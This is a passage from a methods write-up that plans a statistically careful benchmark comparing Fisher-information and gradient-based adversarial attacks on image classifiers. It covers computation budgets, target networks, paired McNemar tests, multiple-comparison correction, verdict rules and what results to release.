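Each attack gets one starting point. Carlini and colleagues note that random starting points can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by 10%. That is more than OSSA's lead over FGM on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so giving only one attack extra starts could change which appears stronger.

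To avoid rounding errors on very confident predictions, the code should compute the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic and rescale the weights on the logits to length 1 before each backward pass.

The two length searches take 72 forward passes, which leaves 1,928 for the steps:

| Direction | Passes per step | Steps, 10 classes | Steps, 100 classes | Steps, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 964 | 964 | 964 |
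| Fisher, all class gradients | 11, 101 or 1,001 | 175 | 19 | 1 |
| Fisher, ten rounds of Jacobian products | 22 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

The Fisher attacks use all the class gradients on ten-class models and Jacobian products on the others. The experiment should also let them start each power iteration from the previous step's eigenvector, since it is meant to test Fisher information at its best. Zhang and colleagues likewise start power iteration from an approximate solution to speed up convergence. If two rounds are then enough, a step takes six passes and the attack gets 321 steps.

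The benchmark uses the ten-step attacks to compare directions at equal numbers of steps, regardless of how much computation each step takes, and the longest attacks to compare them at equal computation. The 18 combinations give only 16 different attacks, because in a one-step Fisher attack the length search determines the sign and the objective has no effect.

### Five planned comparisons

| Question | Comparison |
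|---|---|
| Is the eigenvector a better single step? | Fisher against gradient, cross-entropy, one step |
| Is the divergence a better objective? | Divergence against cross-entropy, both with gradients, 2,000 passes |
| Does the eigenvector help when both attacks maximise the divergence? | Fisher against gradient, divergence, ten steps |
| Is a Fisher attack stronger for the same computation? | Best Fisher attack against best gradient attack, 2,000 passes |
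| Does a Fisher attack improve an ensemble? | Best gradient attack plus best Fisher attack, against the two best gradient attacks, 1,000 passes for each attack |

The one-step comparison repeats the test of OSSA against FGM, but lets FGM try both signs. The fourth row tests the most important claim, that Fisher information gives a stronger attack.

To tune the attacks, the evaluator tries three values of $a$ and three logit scales for each objective, on 1,000 images that the main experiment does not use, so each direction gets 27 attempts. The evaluator then keeps the best settings fixed for the main experiment.

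The ensemble comparison answers an objection to scoring attacks separately. Scionis and colleagues argue that AttackBench gives every attack its own budget and score, although attacks can be complementary. They would instead share one total budget across the pool of attacks. Cinà and colleagues partly agree. None of the attacks they ranked reached 100% optimality, and they take this as a reason to combine attacks.

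The objection is right for someone who has to test a model, but an ensemble result alone can't settle the Fisher claim. If adding OSSA to a pool of attacks fools the model on 50 more images, the reason could be the eigenvector, the divergence, or just different starting points. The single-attack comparisons can identify the cause, and the ensemble comparison can then show whether the attack is useful in practice.

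### Target models

The benchmark starts with linear models to check the code. A formula gives the smallest perturbation for a linear model, so an attack that reports a smaller one must contain an error. The 2,000-pass gradient attacks should come within 1% of the true minimum on random linear models with 10 and 100 classes. On a two-class model, the one-step Fisher and gradient attacks should agree. On the three-class cases A and B, the one-step cross-entropy attacks should reproduce the norms in the earlier table.

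The main experiment then uses eight networks:

| Role | Classes | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | A WideResNet-28-10 |
| Robust | 10 | One trained on ℓ2 perturbations, and one that combines adversarial training with data augmentation |
| Robust | 100 | Two adversarially trained networks with different architectures |
| Robust | 1,000 | An adversarially trained convolutional network and an adversarially trained vision transformer |
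| Diagnostic | 10 | A network whose defence obscures its gradients |

AttackBench already includes five of these, so their results can be checked against its published scores. It has no models with 100 classes, but RobustBench does. The experiment uses all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 5,000 validation images for ImageNet.

The benchmark can use a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions, to test an explanation proposed by Wei and colleagues. They found the Fisher direction less stable on the transformer and blame this for SCP's weaker results there. If they are right, the Fisher attack should do worse relative to the gradient attack on the transformer than on the convolutional network. They also found that the average length of the input gradient varied more between batches of images on the transformer, with a standard deviation of 35%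 of the mean, compared with 25% on a ResNet-18. This variation is weak evidence for their explanation, though, because both attacks discard the length and keep only the direction.

The experiment leaves out networks trained on FGM examples and the eigenvalue-suppressing defence of Shen and colleagues, because each was designed to counter one of the two attacks. The gradient-obscuring network is included only as a diagnostic for masking and doesn't count when deciding which attack is stronger.

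A separate test is needed to isolate the effect of the number of classes, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in their images and networks. The test divides 100 ImageNet classes, which have 5,000 validation images in total, into ten groups of ten. It attacks each image three times on the same network with the same weights, keeping first only the ten logits of the image's group, then the logits of all 100 classes, and finally all 1,000 logits. A fourth run keeps only two logits, to repeat the code's two-class check on a deep network. The test uses the one-step and ten-step attacks, so the extra computation that more classes require does not affect the result.

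### Paired tests

Both attacks run on the same images, so the right test looks at the images on which they disagree. At a chosen budget, let $b$ be the number of images that only the Fisher attack breaks and $c$ the number that only the gradient attack breaks. McNemar's statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Images that both attacks break, or neither does, drop out of the formula. So do images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Suppose the Fisher attack breaks 70 more images out of 10,000:

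| Only Fisher breaks | Only gradient breaks | Disagreements | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 130 | 37.7 | 0.0000000008 |
| 550 | 480 | 1,030 | 4.8 | 0.03 |

If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 130 tosses is typically about 11, so a lead of 70 is very unlikely to be chance. In 1,030 tosses the difference is typically about 32, so a lead of 70 is much less surprising.

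Success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. If the rates were 60.7% and 60.0%, an unpaired test, which treats them as coming from separate sets of images, would put the lead at one standard error in both cases. Zhao and colleagues give only overall rates for OSSA and FGM, so nobody can run the paired test on their results.

The usual approximation for the p-value becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles via an ensemble*, which uses McNemar's test to compare classifiers, switches to another version of the test below 20 disagreements. The two candidates are the exact test, which computes the p-value from the binomial distribution, and the mid-p test, which does the same but gives the observed outcome half weight. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared them in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*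 and recommend mid-p because the exact test is too cautious.

*SIR* (2026), a paper on attacking AI agents that operate computers, shows how much the choice between the exact and mid-p tests can matter in a small experiment. It used the exact test on 50 cases per agent, and the largest unadjusted p-value in its nine comparisons was 0.031. The exact test gives this value when there are six disagreements and all favour the same attack. The mid-p test would give 0.016. The Fisher experiment should use mid-p throughout, since it also works when there are many disagreements.

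The budget for each test has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. A simple rule is to use the budget at which the baseline succeeds on half of the tuning images. A test at a single budget doesn't measure how much smaller one attack's perturbations are than the other's, so the experiment also compares mean norms. It caps each norm at twice the test budget and assigns failures that same value.

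A bootstrap gives an interval for the percentage reduction in mean distance. The evaluator resamples the images with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each image's two distances together, and recalculates the reduction each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Keeping the pairs together makes the interval much narrower. Zhao and colleagues report mean norms of 1.11 and 1.06 for CIFAR-10. Suppose an evaluator finds the same means on 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for each attack and a correlation of 0.95 between them. The 95% interval for the difference is then 0.038 to 0.062. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to −0.003 to 0.103, which includes zero, so the result would look inconclusive.

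### Seeds and multiple comparisons

A different random start can change which images an attack breaks. The evaluator therefore repeats each attack with four more seeds on 1,000 of the images, using the same starts for the Fisher and gradient attacks. On CIFAR this adds 40% to the computation, whereas using all 10,000 images would add 400%. The extra runs measure how much the results vary between seeds but do not add observations to McNemar's test. *SIR* likewise counts each case once, however many attempts the attack made.

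Training is random too, and the other attack might do better on a network retrained from another seed. Comparing the six robust networks doesn't isolate this effect, since they also differ in design. The evaluator should train five copies of a small network, such as a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from different seeds and report how much the Fisher attack's lead varies between them.

Five questions on seven networks (leaving out the diagnostic one) make 35 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, one or two would probably look significant even if the attacks were equally strong. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/35, or 0.0014, the next smallest with 0.05/34, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The lead with 130 disagreements passes easily, but the one with 1,030 passes only if all 34 other tests do.

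This is also why the experiment has only five planned comparisons. Testing all 120 pairs of the 16 attacks on seven networks would take 840 tests, about 42 of which would give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

### What would support, limit or refute the claim

A Fisher attack wins on a network if it meets three conditions:

- Its success rate is significantly higher after Holm's correction.
- Its mean norm is at least 2% lower, and the 95% interval for the reduction lies entirely above zero.
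- It has the lower mean norm with all five seeds.

The 2% threshold is close to the smallest reduction Zhao and colleagues report, 2.1% on ImageNet. With thousands of images, a reduction of 0.3% could be statistically significant but would hardly matter to an evaluator.

| Result | Verdict on the Fisher claim |
|---|---|
| With 2,000 passes, the best Fisher attack wins on at least four of the six robust networks, including one for each number of classes | Supported |
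| It wins only on the undefended network, or only with certain numbers of classes | Limited to those models |
| A Fisher attack wins with one step but not with 2,000 passes | Limited to one-step attacks |
| Divergence beats cross-entropy, but the eigenvector adds nothing to it | Limited to the objective; gradients are enough |
| It does not win alone but improves the ensemble | Limited to use alongside other attacks |
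| With 2,000 passes, the interval for the reduction lies entirely below 2% on at least five robust networks | Refuted as a general claim of greater strength |

Several of the limited verdicts can hold at once, and the fifth can hold even if the general claim is refuted. Failing to win does not refute the general claim, because a wide interval may include both zero and a useful reduction. If the results fit none of the rows, the experiment is inconclusive and needs more images or networks.

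The numbers four and five are judgements, and someone else might reasonably ask for wins on all six networks. It matters more that the evaluator publishes the rules before running the attacks, so that nobody can choose rules to suit the results.

### Where the 2019 checklist falls short

The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 is the closest thing to a standard procedure. It groups its advice into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, and say that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

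Much of the list carries over, but its purpose is to find out whether a defence works. For that, one successful attack is enough, and it doesn't matter which attack it was or whether the others had a fair chance. A comparison of attacks needs more in five places:

| Checklist advice for testing a defence | What comparing attacks also needs |
|---|---|
| If in doubt, choose stronger attack settings | The same number of attempts at tuning for each attack |
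| Double the iterations and check that the success rate does not rise | Results at equal computation, even if neither attack has converged |
| For each image, report whether any attack succeeds | The distance that every attack found for every image |
| Try a new attack on models known to be broken | Models whose smallest perturbation is known |
| Describe all attacks and their settings | Pass counts, paired tests and rules for the verdict |

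The advice on iterations shows the difference most clearly. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can compute 100 gradient steps can almost always compute 1,000, so evaluators should test a defence against an attack that has converged. But if two attacks converge to the same perturbations, the one that needs a tenth of the passes is the better tool. The evaluator should therefore judge the attacks at the limit of 2,000 passes, but also rerun the best ones with 4,000 on 1,000 images. If only the Fisher attack improves, the 2,000-pass limit understated its strength, and the evaluator should report this with the published result.

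The advice to combine attacks image by image has a similar limitation. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, the combined robust accuracy is zero. That is the right result for the model, but it doesn't show that either attack alone would have left robust accuracy at 50%.

The checklist has no item on statistical tests. This omission matters more when an attack leads by 0.7 percentage points than when a defence's robust accuracy falls from 50% to 5%.

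### What to release

Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing source code and trained models. They recall that when Athalye and colleagues re-examined the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. For this experiment, the release should include:

- the distance for each image, attack, seed and network, with failures marked as failures and not as a large number;
- the successful perturbations from the main runs, so that anyone can check them without repeating the search;
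- forward and backward passes for each image, counted separately, and running times with the type of hardware;
- the code, library versions and random seeds, and a single command that runs one attack on one image;
- the network weights, or the exact version of each public model;
- all 27 settings tried for each direction, with their results on the tuning images;
- the dated plan, with the comparisons, budgets and decision rules.

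Each distance also needs a reliable link to its image, because a paired test gives the wrong answer if two files list the images in different orders. Cinà and colleagues store each result under a hash, a short code computed from the image's pixel values. A researcher who develops a new attack can then run it on the same networks and compare it with all 16 without rerunning them.
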